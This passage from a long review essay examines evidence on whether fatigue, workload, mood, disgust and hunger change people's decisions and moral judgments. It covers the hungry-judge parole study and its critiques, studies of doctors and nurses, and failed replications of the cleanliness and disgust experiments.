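On questions with an obvious default, such as whether to leave things as they are, fatigue could therefore push many people in the same direction and move the average. On questions without one, it would mostly add reversals, which largely cancel out when the sample is evenly divided. The model doesn't predict how large the effect of an hour's work would be, so that has to be measured. Andersson and colleagues found no sign of a drift towards personal defaults or of more cautious ratings among Swedish telephone nurses.

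### After six hours of hard work

Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) tested preferences directly in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control*. For six and a quarter hours, 40 people watched letters appear on a screen every 1.6 seconds and answered questions about them. The 24 people in the hard group said whether each letter matched the one three places back, or switched often between two rules for classifying letters. The 16 in the easy group had to remember only the previous letter and rarely switched rules.

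After every 24 letters, participants made four choices between €50 with a large drawback and a smaller reward with little or no drawback. The drawback could be a delay in payment, half an hour of mental work, half an hour on an exercise bike or a risk of getting nothing. The researchers adjusted the smaller rewards for each person beforehand so that everyone started the day choosing them about half the time.

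Over the day, people in the hard group increasingly chose options that involved less waiting, mental effort or physical effort, but their choices about risk showed no such shift. The easy group's choices did not change significantly. A general decline in the quality of decisions would probably have affected choices about risk too, so the pattern fits the idea that fatigue specifically makes waiting and effort less attractive.

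Both groups reported growing more tired during the day, by about the same amount. Wiehler and colleagues conclude that people are poor judges of this kind of fatigue. If they are right, a survey that asks people how tired they are may miss those whose preferences have changed. But since the two groups felt equally tired, it's also possible that tiredness didn't cause the difference. Frustration at making mistakes is a less likely cause, because the participants got no feedback and their error rates did not account for the shift.

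The results only partly fit the information-cost model, in which a higher information cost weakens the influence of value on choice. Wiehler and colleagues estimated how strongly value influenced each person's choices and found no significant difference between the groups in how this changed over the day. Instead, they found a change in people's general bias towards the option that demanded less effort or patience, regardless of what the options were worth. People also did not choose faster as the day went on, which is evidence against a switch to quicker rules. However, the hard group's pupils widened less during choices, which the researchers take as a sign of less careful deliberation. Fatigue may have made options that demanded effort or patience less appealing, as well as making it harder to think about them.

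The size of the shift is uncertain because the experiment had 40 participants. An earlier experiment, *Neural mechanisms underlying the impact of daylong cognitive work on economic decisions*, also found that people preferred immediate rewards more after a day of hard tasks than after a day of easy ones. This supports the result, but the same laboratory ran both experiments.

Wiehler and colleagues also propose a biological cause. Brain scans at the end of the day showed that the hard group had more glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal, in a region involved in mental control. They suggest that the brain has to clear this build-up and that doing so makes further control more taxing. The scans that measured concentration don't show whether the glutamate was inside or outside the cells, so the researchers inferred this from how it diffused. Otto (2026) reviews theories of why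 mental effort feels taxing and finds no consensus. The finding that people's choices changed doesn't depend on this explanation being correct.

### Steady averages after an hour of effort

An experiment in Singapore suggests that fatigue could make individual preferences less stable without changing the average (Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih, 2015, *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*). Students first made 365 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble. One group then spent 60 to 90 minutes on a demanding memory task, while a control group watched nature films or Disney cartoons. Afterwards, both groups faced the same kinds of choices again.

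The researchers expected tired students to switch to an easier strategy. Instead of working out a gamble's average payout, for example, they might judge it by its chance of winning, which they could see at a glance. The researchers found no switch, and no change in the average willingness to take risks. But the tired students' earlier choices predicted their later ones less well than the control group's did. For gambles with something to win, the test-retest correlation for risk preference was 0.56 in the tired group and 0.94 in the control group. For gambles with something to lose, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.74. All ten correlations the researchers compared were lower in the tired group, five of them significantly.

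The pattern is tentative because Mullette-Gillman and colleagues noticed it only after looking at the data. The correlation of 0.94 also comes from just 14 people, because many students' choices gave no usable estimate. The researchers randomly assigned only the first 44 students and put all 32 they recruited later in the tired group, so the groups may have differed in ways other than tiredness.

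If the pattern is real, simple carelessness doesn't seem to explain it. The tired students' choices followed the odds and payouts about as closely as before, which random answers would not have done. Fatigue may instead have made some students bolder and others more cautious, with the changes cancelling out on average. In the three-part model, these would be state effects that differ from person to person. To test this, researchers could tire the same people on two separate days and check whether each person's choices shift in a similar way both times.

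### Getting tired during a long survey

Answering questions takes mental effort, so a long choice survey could change the preferences it is meant to record. The effects of fatigue and practice are hard to separate because both grow with the number of questions. People may pay less attention to differences between the options as they tire, but they may also notice those differences more easily as they become familiar with the task. If the two effects are equally strong, they will cancel out, and people will look as consistent at the end of the survey as at the start.

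Response speed is a poor guide to which effect is stronger. In the Singapore experiment, the tired students and the control group, who had been watching cartoons, both answered about half a second faster the second time. The faster answers were due to practice, though without the control group they might have looked like impatience.

Consistency can also be misleading. In the gambling experiment by Spicer and colleagues, the people who grew more consistent also came to rely more on rules of thumb, perhaps because of practice or because they grew less willing to think about each gamble afresh.

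The easy group in the Paris experiment faced the same schedule of choices about money, delay and effort as the hard group for over six hours, and their preferences didn't change significantly. Making many decisions was therefore not enough to cause the shift in the hard group. However, 16 people are too few to rule out a small effect, and choosing between two rewards is simpler than answering most questions in a moral or environmental survey.

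An ordinary survey is also much shorter than the tasks that have reliably tired people. At the pace of the kidney study, people would need to judge about 200 pairs of patients to work as long as participants did in the 2025 depletion experiments, where the task was chosen to be difficult. Fatigue from taking the kidney survey is therefore unlikely to explain many of the changed answers, though some people may have arrived tired.

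A stricter test would randomise the order of the questions, so that the late ones are no harder than the early ones, and repeat some of them at the end. It would also give half of the participants a rest before the final block. Rest should relieve fatigue but leave most of what people have learned intact, so if the rested participants answered more consistently than the others, that would suggest fatigue makes answers less consistent. Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2021), in *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, found that fatigue has two components, which rise and fall on different timescales and both make people less willing to work for a reward. A short rest might therefore relieve only part of the fatigue.

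## Do judges and clinicians decide differently late in a session or shift?

Judges and clinicians make many similar decisions a day, so researchers have searched their records for signs of decision fatigue, a hypothesized tendency to choose easy or default options after making many decisions. The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole boards, where prisoners were far less likely to get a favorable ruling just before the judge's meal breaks than just after. At least part of that pattern probably came from the order in which the judges heard cases. Later studies with more data have mostly found small effects or none, although doctors seem to decide differently when handling many patients at once.

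### The parole boards

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges had an average of 22 years' experience and sat on two boards that handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests. Most of the prisoners wanted parole, and the rest wanted another change, such as a move to a different prison. A judge typically heard 23 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each.

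A late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session. The share fell to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the judge had eaten. All eight judges were more likely to grant a request at the start of a session than at the end.

The near-zero figure describes the latest positions in a session, which only the longer sessions reached. The difference between the first three cases of a session and the last three is smaller but still large. Among men with a rehabilitation plan and no earlier prison term, judges granted 52% to 63% of requests in the first three cases, depending on how long the men had served, and 9% to 27% in the last three.

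Danziger and colleagues suggest that refusing was the easier choice. A refusal leaves the prisoner where he is, and nearly half of the refusals only postponed the decision to a later hearing. Approvals took longer (7.4 minutes on average, against 5.2) and needed longer written rulings (90 words against 47). A judge who found it harder to think as the session went on might therefore have refused more often, as the effort-cost model predicts for choices with an obvious default.

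The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for the seriousness of the crime, the time served, earlier prison terms and access to a rehabilitation programme. Judges who had granted more requests earlier in the day were also more likely to grant the next one, which suggests they were not using up a daily quota of approvals. But Danziger and colleagues did not measure fatigue, hunger or mood. Every break combined food with rest, so they could not tell which of the two mattered. The finding's popular name, "the hungry judge effect", therefore goes beyond their evidence.

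### Were the cases in random order?

The comparison is fair only if prisoners heard late in a session had cases as strong as those heard early. Danziger and colleagues argued that this was so, because the order depended mainly on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and judges chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decisions at Cornell University, was not convinced. In Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011), he suggests that the judges may have ordered their cases without the researchers realising it.

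Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon reported that the order of cases was not random, after interviewing people involved in the hearings and examining the original data along with some of their own. According to *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022), they found that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. These prisoners made up about a third of the cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with one. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their best cases first.

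Danziger and colleagues replied that their results held when they took legal representation into account. Glöckner and Chatziathanasiou both point out that Danziger and colleagues did not report whether this made the effect smaller. Danziger and colleagues also denied that the boards grouped cases by prison, but they had data on this for only five of the 50 days.

Legal representation can't explain the whole pattern. Even if every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and nobody at the end did, these success rates would produce a fall of only 20 percentage points, from 35% to 15%, which is about a third of the reported drop. Lawyers who put their strongest cases first could have added to the drop.

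### How a judge who never tires could show the same pattern

Glöckner simulated a judge who never gets tired or hungry and hears cases in random order. The judge has an hour for each session and won't start a case that would run over. Because approvals take longer than refusals, they are more likely to be put off until after the break.

Suppose 100 cases are waiting, of which 36 deserve approval and 64 do not, as in the Israeli data. In one version of the simulation, approvals take 7.4 minutes on average and refusals take 5.2, each with a standard deviation of two minutes. With five minutes left, only 12% of the approvals would fit (about 4 of the 36), compared with 46% of the refusals (about 29 of the 64). Approvals would make up only about 13% of the cases the judge could finish (4.3 ÷ 33.8).

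The same assumptions give the figures for other amounts of time:

| Minutes left | Approvals that fit | Refusals that fit | Approvals as a share of cases that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | nearly all | nearly all | 36% |
| 7 | 43% | 81% | 23% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

The postponed case comes first in the next session and is more likely than usual to be approved. This raises the approval rate right after a break to about 45% in the simulation.

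To postpone the right cases, the judge needs some idea beforehand of how long each will take, but not of how it will end. The thickness of the file or the presence of a lawyer might be enough of a clue. Danziger and colleagues say that judges learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared, but the researchers did not control the hearings and could not rule out every such clue.

Glöckner also simulated a judge with no foresight, who stops only after a case has run past the time limit. At first, approvals did not decline. But Danziger and colleagues had left the last 5% of cases in each session out of their graph, because few sessions lasted that long. When Glöckner did the same, and also made each ruling slightly more likely to match the one before, approvals fell by about 15 percentage points over a session. Approvals tend to take longer, so a case that overruns is likely to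 be one, and leaving out the last cases removes more approvals than refusals.

The steepness of the decline depends heavily on how much case lengths vary. The real rulings had a standard deviation of about five minutes, not two. Glöckner also tried a more realistic distribution, with many short cases and a few very long ones, and reports a similar downward trend. However, under that distribution 38% of approvals and 55% of refusals would fit into the last five minutes, so approvals would still make up about 28% of the cases that fit. The expected share of approvals cannot fall below about 25% under this distribution, so time management would explain a decline but not one to nearly zero.

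Time management also does not easily explain why judges granted so many requests first thing in the morning, since they would rarely have carried a case over from the day before. Glöckner estimates that time management could account for 15 to 45 percentage points of the roughly 60-point drop.

Chatziathanasiou goes further and concludes that there is no hungry judge effect. The objections show only that several ordinary causes could have produced much of the pattern, and that we can't determine from the study how much fatigue contributed. A reanalysis might have helped, but the people who gave Danziger and colleagues access to the data did not allow them to share it.

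The size of the reported effect is another reason for doubt. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a d of about 2, more than six times the effect that the most favourable recent ego depletion experiments found after 30 to 40 minutes of demanding work. The psychologist Daniel Lakens, quoted by Chatziathanasiou, argues that if hunger affected people this strongly, "our society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45".

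The dispute matters in practice because people who want courts to use automated decision aids often cite the hungry-judge study as evidence of how biased human judges are. Chatziathanasiou accepts that human bias can be a good argument for such tools but objects to basing that argument on this study.

### Arraignments, traffic cases and bail

Rachlinski said in 2011 that he wanted to see a similar result in another group of judges before believing that the finding was generally important. In the largest test, *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022) examined 96,318 arraignments before 41 judges in a large American city. At an arraignment, the judge either releases the defendant unconditionally before trial or imposes a condition, usually bail. Few defendants could pay bail on the spot, so most of those given bail went to jail.

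The raw release rate fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 a.m., as decision fatigue would predict, but the mix of cases also changed over those hours, including the share of felonies. Once Shroff and Vamvourellis adjusted for the charge, the defendant's record, the judge and other details, the rate fell by about six points between 10 a.m. and the 1 p.m. lunch break. It fell by about the same amount in the evening session before dinner, but did not fall in the sessions after lunch and after dinner.

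A drop of six percentage points, say from 61% to 55%, corresponds to a d of about 0.14. A drop of that size may matter a great deal to the defendants, but it is about a tenth of the drop in the Israeli study.

Meals made no detectable difference. Judges took lunch at a fixed time, and the exact timing of each case depended on things like transport and paperwork, so defendants seen just before lunch should have been much like those seen just after. The release rate was 0.5 percentage points higher in the half hour after lunch than in the half hour before (95% confidence interval −2 to 3). A recovery close to the size of the one in the Israeli study would have been obvious. Judges also agreed with prosecutors' requests about as often at the end of a session as at the beginning, but they rejected these requests so often that agreeing may not have been their default.

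The study was limited by the court's records, which could not capture everything that judges noticed, such as a defendant's manner, and these unrecorded details might have changed with the hour. It also looked at arraignments, which can last only a few minutes and so may not be very tiring. Shroff and Vamvourellis still think that decision fatigue is real, because many careful field studies have found it, but they doubt that theories of depleted mental resources explain it.

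Smaller court studies give mixed results. *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2024) covers every traffic case heard in Pulaski County, Arkansas, in 2019 and 2020. At arraignments, judges were less likely to dismiss charges at the end of a session than at the beginning, but there was no such pattern at trials. If fatigue were the cause, we might expect at least as strong an effect at trials, which usually demand more thought. Hemrajani and Hobert suggest that fatigue depends on the context, but the difference could also arise if courts schedule the two kinds of hearing differently.

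*Tired Judges?* (2022) reports on 284 bail hearings in two New Jersey jurisdictions. Both judges' bail amounts were related to case order and session length, but only one judge's level of engagement was. According to Shroff and Vamvourellis, the study found no evidence that fatigue affected how often judges departed from prosecutors' recommendations. With so few hearings and only two judges, it is hard to separate fatigue from differences in the cases or from chance.

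None of these court studies has reproduced the sharp rise and fall found in the Israeli study. A follow-up that was unpublished when Andersson and colleagues mentioned it comes closest to confirming it, with a similar pattern but a weaker effect.

### Doctors' decisions by the hour

Medical studies have often reported that care changes over the working day. Shroff and Vamvourellis cite Linder and colleagues (2014), who found that clinicians prescribed more unnecessary antibiotics as the day went on, and Hsiang and colleagues (2019), who found that clinicians ordered fewer cancer screenings later in the day. Andersson and colleagues describe earlier work by Persson and colleagues at an orthopaedic clinic, where surgeons scheduled an operation for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift but 20% of the last.

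Fatigue could explain all of these findings, partly because researchers can make almost any change fit it. Prescribing an antibiotic may be the easy way to end an appointment, and skipping a screening test saves effort. If a clinic had ordered more tests in the afternoon, researchers could have called that the safe option for a tired doctor. Andersson and colleagues argue that this freedom to interpret results is the main weakness of the research, because few researchers specified a prediction and an analysis before seeing the data.

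*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 publications, 72 of them quantitative. About 45% of the quantitative tests showed a significant effect of decision fatigue. Chance alone would produce far fewer significant results if researchers had reported every test. The 45% is a share of tests, so it doesn't measure how likely the hypothesis is to be true or how many decisions fatigue affects. Selective publication could raise the figure, and so could differences between morning and afternoon patients, which would produce real patterns unrelated to fatigue. The review also found that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly.

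Differences between decisions made at different hours may reflect different cases rather than fatigue. Swedish telephone nurses, who rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen, gave the highest rating to 14.8% of callers at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. Nurses may be more cautious when tired, or people who call at midnight may be sicker or have nowhere else to go because their local clinic is closed.

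### Tired and fresh nurses on the same afternoon

Andersson and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing nurses who took calls at the same hour but had started work at different times. Their study was a registered report, and they chose its comparisons in advance by exploring 203,100 earlier judgments from the same service.

Morning and afternoon shifts overlapped for part of the afternoon. During the overlap, morning nurses had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while afternoon nurses had worked 0.6 hours and taken about four. Calls went to nurses in an essentially random order, so both groups should have received the same mix of callers. The nurses also rotated between shifts, which makes it unlikely that one group was naturally more cautious.

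Andersson and colleagues also compared calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, during periods when a nurse was taking one call after another. They expected tired nurses to rate calls as more urgent and to choose their own usual rating for a given type of complaint more often.

The full dataset covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, but only a small part of it met the conditions for these comparisons. The tests of urgency used 9,648 calls from the overlapping shifts and 3,794 from around breaks. The tests of usual ratings used 6,158 and 2,779 calls, respectively.

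| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect of more time at work | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| End against start of shift | Nurse's usual rating | odds 7% higher | about 67 |
| End against start of shift | Urgency | d = 0.05 | about 22 |
| Before against after a break | Nurse's usual rating | odds 9% lower | about 26 |
| Before against after a break | Urgency | d = −0.04 | about 48 |

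The Bayes factor of 22 means that the observed ratings were 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it raised urgency. All four results favoured no effect, and the estimates around breaks were in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

These Bayes factors sound more decisive than they are, because they depend on the effect sizes assumed under the rival hypothesis. Andersson and colleagues assumed a very broad range, treating a ten-point change in urgency as quite possible even though the scale only runs from 0 to 4. A tiny observed effect counts heavily against a hypothesis that broad. If they had assumed effects of around d = 0.2, the result for urgency at the end of a shift would hardly have favoured either side.

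For urgency at the end of a shift, the 95% interval ran from about zero to d = 0.10. This is good evidence against the effect of 0.2 that Andersson and colleagues had set out to detect, which was half the size of the one at the orthopaedic clinic, but a much smaller effect remains possible.

The study also covered only one organisation, and the nurses used software that guided them through a caller's symptoms, which might keep ratings steady even when a nurse is tired. Andersson and colleagues did not ask nurses how tired they felt, and they had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, some of which may have been spent on paperwork. Even so, comparing overlapping shifts is the best field test of decision fatigue described here, because it separates time at work from time of day.

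### Being busy is different from being tired

Unlike a telephone nurse, who deals with one caller at a time, a doctor in an emergency department may have ten patients at once and has to keep track of the others while deciding what to do about one. Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking versus Doing*, studied this kind of mental load in 76,001 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco.

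The researchers first estimated how demanding each patient was likely to be, using only information available before a doctor took the case, such as the patient's main complaint and vital signs. A doctor's load at any moment was the sum of these estimates for all the other patients the doctor had dealt with in the previous 90 minutes. They left out the current patient because a difficult case would otherwise raise both the load and the chance of admission.

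Doctors were 28% more likely to admit a patient to hospital when their load was in the highest tenth than when it was in the lowest. A doctor who admitted 20 out of 100 similar patients at the lightest load would admit about 26 at the heaviest. These figures compare the same doctor at different times, with patients who had similar complaints and urgency.

Load differs from accumulated fatigue because it can rise or fall within an hour. A doctor may start a long shift fresh but with eight difficult patients, and end it exhausted with only one. Handel and colleagues adjusted for load earlier in the shift and for how long the doctor had been working, so their result is about current load and does not conflict with the lack of an effect among the Swedish nurses.

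The proposed explanation resembles the effort-cost model. When other patients take up a doctor's attention, thinking about this one becomes harder but ordering a blood test does not, so we would expect the doctor to think less and test more. Doctors ordered about 9% more diagnostic tests at a time in the busiest fifth of cases than in the least busy fifth. They used common tests more and rare, more specific tests less. Their medication orders barely changed, so they were not ordering more of everything.

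The extra admissions seem to have been mostly a precaution, since the patients whom doctors admitted because of heavy load were healthier on average than other admitted patients. The emergency department was usually well below capacity, so a shortage of beds there did not appear to explain the increase.

The 28% figure for admissions is less certain than the results on tests, because Handel and colleagues used the highest load that the doctor reached at any point during the patient's visit. A longer visit gives load more time to reach a high peak, and patients who need admission may stay longer for other reasons. They adjusted for the patient's complaint and urgency and for the hour of the shift, but this may not remove the problem completely. For tests, they measured load at the moment of each order, so those results are better evidence that load changes how doctors work.

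### Different cases cannot show a changed mind

Even a perfect study of court or hospital records would not settle the question about Ruth's two answers. A judge normally rules on a request only once, so the records don't show how the same judge would have ruled on the same file at another time of day.

Comparing groups of similar cases can show how much the hour or the workload changes decisions on average, but not how many individual decisions it changes. Suppose a court releases 61 of 100 defendants early in a session and 55 of 100 similar defendants late in it. At least six of the later defendants would have had a different result earlier. But the number could be 20, if 13 who would have been released earlier were held and seven who would have been held were released.

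Changes in opposite directions could also cancel out completely, so the lack of a drop after lunch in the American arraignments doesn't show that each judge was consistent. The Swedish study is a little better evidence of consistency, because erratic nurses would have chosen their usual ratings less often. However, a nurse's usual rating for chest pain is an average over many callers, some of whom need help sooner than others.

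To see whether people change their minds, researchers would have to give them the same case twice. Judges could rule on a written file early in one session and on a lightly disguised copy late in another. Nurses could rate recorded calls in the same way. Researchers would also have to present some cases twice at the same point in a session, to allow for ordinary inconsistency.

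## Do mood, disgust and hunger change what people judge right or say they want?

A person's mood and hunger can vary even when they are equally rested. Psychologists have reported that such feelings change people's moral judgments and stated preferences, sometimes by a lot, but most of the largest effects almost disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments with more people. Evidence that happiness makes people less attached to moral rules is mixed. Hunger seems to change choices about food more clearly than other choices.

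### Three ways a feeling could change an answer

Suppose Ruth watches a comedy and then has to choose between two kidney patients. She may treat her feelings as information. People often judge something by how they feel about it, and they may mistake a feeling that came from somewhere else for a reaction to the question. Ruth might find it less troubling than usual to turn a patient down because she is still amused. If she realised the film had caused her good mood, she could allow for it, and the effect should disappear.

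Mood might also change how carefully people think. A common version of this idea is that cheerful people rely on habits and first impressions, while sad people look harder at the details. A good mood would then act much like a higher cost of information in the fatigue model.

Or a feeling might change what a person values. A hungry person wants a sandwich more than a full one does, and knowing why she is hungry doesn't make her want it less. This kind of effect should be strongest for things related to the feeling, such as food when someone is hungry.

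Ruth's amusement is an incidental mood, because its cause has nothing to do with the patients. Pity for the patient who had waited five years would be an integral emotion, one that the question itself provoked. Gawronski and Ng (2024) draw this distinction in *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas. The distinction matters because pity may be a response to something morally important about the patient, while amusement at a film is not. Evidence that people feel strongly about a dilemma therefore doesn't show that an unrelated mood would change their verdict.

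People who are easily disgusted tend to be more conservative on some moral issues, but Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* warns against concluding that a few minutes of disgust would make someone more conservative. To find out, researchers have to change people's feelings and then ask for their judgments.

### Amusement and the footbridge

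Valdesolo and DeSteno (2006), in *Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment*, showed 79 people five minutes of either the comedy programme *Saturday Night Live* or a documentary about a Spanish village. Everyone then read two dilemmas in random order. In the footbridge dilemma, a person can push a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people. In the trolley dilemma, saving the five requires less direct force, but one person still dies.

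Valdesolo and DeSteno reasoned that the thought of pushing someone causes a brief negative feeling, which people take as a sign that the act is wrong. They expected amusement to weaken this feeling, but to make no difference in the trolley dilemma, where they thought the feeling was already weak.

As predicted, more people called pushing the man appropriate after watching the comedy (10 of 41, or 24%) than after watching the documentary (3 of 38, or 8%). In the trolley dilemma, large majorities of both groups approved of the sacrifice. People who took longer over the footbridge dilemma were more likely to approve of pushing, but this was equally true in both groups, so there was no sign that amusement worked by changing how people deliberated.

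The experiment is weak support for a general claim. If one of the ten amused people who approved had answered differently, the difference between the groups would not have been statistically significant. Even in the amused group, three-quarters refused to push.

### Consequences, norms and reluctance to act

A person might approve of pushing because they care more about saving lives, care less about the rule against killing, or are more willing to act in general. A single dilemma can't separate these explanations. In *Effects of incidental emotions on moral dilemma judgments*, Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2018) used the CNI (consequences, norms and inaction) model to separate them.

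The method requires four versions of each dilemma. In one set, a hospital director must decide how to treat a student with a contagious virus. In two versions, the director can give her a drug that would stop the virus spreading but kill her, which a moral norm forbids. In the other two, the director can take her out of quarantine for treatment that would save her life, which a moral norm requires. In each pair, the virus is deadly to others in one version and only causes stomach cramps in the other, so acting does more good than harm in one and more harm than good in the other.

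The model treats each answer as the outcome of up to three steps. With probability C, the person follows the consequences. Otherwise, with probability N, they follow the norm. If they do neither, they choose inaction with probability I. When a norm forbids an act that would do more good than harm, as in the footbridge dilemma, the chance that a person supports the act is:

C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

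Suppose C is 0.2, N is 0.6 and I is 0.5. The chance is then 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5), or 36%. It would rise to 40% if N fell to 0.5, if C rose to 0.25 or if I fell to 0.375. The other three versions reveal which of these has happened:

| Version of the dilemma | At first | Weaker norms (N = 0.5) | More weight on consequences (C = 0.25) | Less reluctance to act (I = 0.375) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, acting does more good | 36% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
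| Norm forbids acting, acting does more harm | 16% | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| Norm requires acting, acting does more good | 84% | 80% | 85% | 88% |
| Norm requires acting, acting does more harm | 64% | 60% | 60% | 68% |

Gawronski and colleagues used music to induce happiness, sadness and anger in six experiments, two for each emotion, with 727 people in total. Happy music made people less sensitive to norms, but had no significant effect on their sensitivity to consequences or their reluctance to act. Sad and angry music had no significant effect on any of these three measures.

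This evidence supports the finding that a good mood can change moral judgments but casts doubt on the original explanation. Gawronski and Ng argue that if happiness only made people less horrified by causing harm, they would have become more willing to act in general. Instead, happiness seems to have made breaking a rule feel less bad, including a rule that requires someone to act.

Two unpleasant feelings can also have opposite effects. In two studies of Chinese students that Gawronski and Ng review, writing about an experience of envy made people less sensitive to norms, while writing about guilt made them more sensitive. If feelings serve as information, people must be responding to something more specific than whether they feel good or bad.

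Later evidence on amusement contradicts the earlier results. Düzgün and Bahçekapılı, in *How Do Incidental Emotions Shape Our Moral Judgments?*, randomly assigned 261 people to watch videos that were funny, disgusting, morally uplifting or neutral. The funny videos made people more sensitive to norms, which should make them less willing to push the man off the footbridge. This could be a chance result, since each group had only about 65 people, but the earlier experiments were not much larger. Amusement may also differ from the happiness that music produces, though that wouldn't explain the conflict with Valdesolo and DeSteno, who also used comedy.

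In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin point out that the CNI model depends on people giving odd answers, such as opposing an act that both the norm and the consequences favour. They suggest that many of these answers arise because the scenarios leave it unclear which norm applies or which outcome is worse. If so, happy music might have changed how people read the scenarios rather than how much they cared about rules.

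### Disgust and clean hands

The most striking claims concern disgust. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of this research, describes how Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at an ordinary word, such as "often". Participants then read about Dan, a student representative who often picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. Some condemned him, and one explained that "it just seems like he's up to something". Other researchers induced disgust with a foul-smelling spray, a dirty room or a scene from the film *Trainspotting*. They reasoned that people mistake physical disgust for moral disapproval.

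If disgust makes people harsher, feeling clean might make them more lenient. In 2008 Schnall, Benton and Harvey had 40 students unscramble sentences that contained either neutral words or words about cleanliness, then rate how wrong six acts were. The students given the cleanliness words were more lenient, but the effect (d = −0.60) was not quite statistically significant. In a second experiment, 43 students watched the *Trainspotting* scene, and about half of them washed their hands before giving their ratings. Those who had washed their hands were more lenient (d = −0.85).

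In *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014) repeated both experiments using the original materials. They registered their plans in advance and tested 208 students in the first experiment and 126 in the second, enough to be almost certain of detecting effects as large as the original ones. They found effects of −0.01 and 0.01.

Schnall objected in *Clean Data* that the new participants judged so harshly to begin with that the scale left little room to detect a difference. In the sentence experiment, 38% of ratings in the neutral group were at the top of the scale, compared with 28% in the original. Johnson and colleagues replied in *Hunting for Artifacts* that the same ratings were still sensitive enough to show that women judged more harshly than men. They also found no effect of cleanliness when they removed the most extreme ratings, or when they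 repeated the sentence experiment online with 736 students (d = −0.05).

Counting replications makes the evidence look more balanced than it is. FORRT's *With a Clean Conscience* lists seven attempts to repeat the cleanliness study and classes three as failures, three as successes and one as mixed. Two of the successes had only 60 people each, and the confidence interval for at least one included zero. The third, *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?* (Huang, 2014), found the effect only among people who put little effort into their answers. FORRT lists two attempts to repeat that result, and both failed.

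*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies. The average effect was d = 0.11, so the typical disgusted participant judged more harshly than about 54% of the comparison group. Correcting for publication bias reduced the effect to −0.01. Landy and Goodwin add that flaws in many of the experiments probably also inflated the uncorrected figure.

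Disgusting tastes and smells had the strongest effects in that analysis, so they were the strongest remaining evidence for the theory. In 2011, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz reported that people who drank a bitter herbal tonic judged others far more harshly than people who drank water (d = 1.09) or fruit punch (d = 1.22). They analyzed data from 54 people divided among the three drinks.

In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues combined 11 new studies of the same design, with 1,137 people in total. People rated the tonic 5.8 out of 7 for disgust, compared with 1.4 for water, so it worked as intended. But on a scale from 0 to 100, the average wrongness rating was 70.7 after the tonic, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet drink.

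| Comparison | First experiment (d) | Later test (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean words against neutral words | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Washed hands against unwashed | −0.85 | 0.01 |
| Bitter drink against water | 1.09 | about 0.12 |
| Bitter drink against sweet drink | 1.22 | about −0.05 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are rough conversions from the average ratings, assuming that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 14 points.

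The strongest evidence for an effect comes from the participants who had no idea what the study was about. Their ratings averaged 72.4 after the bitter drink and 67.9 after water, a statistically significant difference. But ratings after the sweet drink were almost as high, at 72.2. As Ghelfi and colleagues point out, any effect might therefore come from drinking something flavoured, whether or not it is disgusting.

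Disgust doesn't seem to make people behave less ethically either. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2020) reports replications of three earlier experiments, with 1,239 people in total, and none of the replications showed an effect.

### Does life seem better on a sunny day?

The idea that people use their feelings as information became well known in large part through Schwarz and Clore (1983), *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being*. They telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives as a whole. People reported less satisfaction on rainy days, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer first mentioned the weather. We would expect this if people had been mistaking a gloomy mood for dissatisfaction with their lives.

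Economists and governments use people's reported life satisfaction as evidence of what makes life better, much as they use stated preferences, though the two are not quite the same. If rain could noticeably lower the satisfaction people report, a survey's results would depend on the weather when they answered.

The study divided 84 participants among six conditions, about 14 in each. *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (Lucas and Lawless, 2013) examined the answers of more than a million Americans over five years. Most aspects of the day's weather were unrelated to life satisfaction, and the few others were only very weakly related to it.

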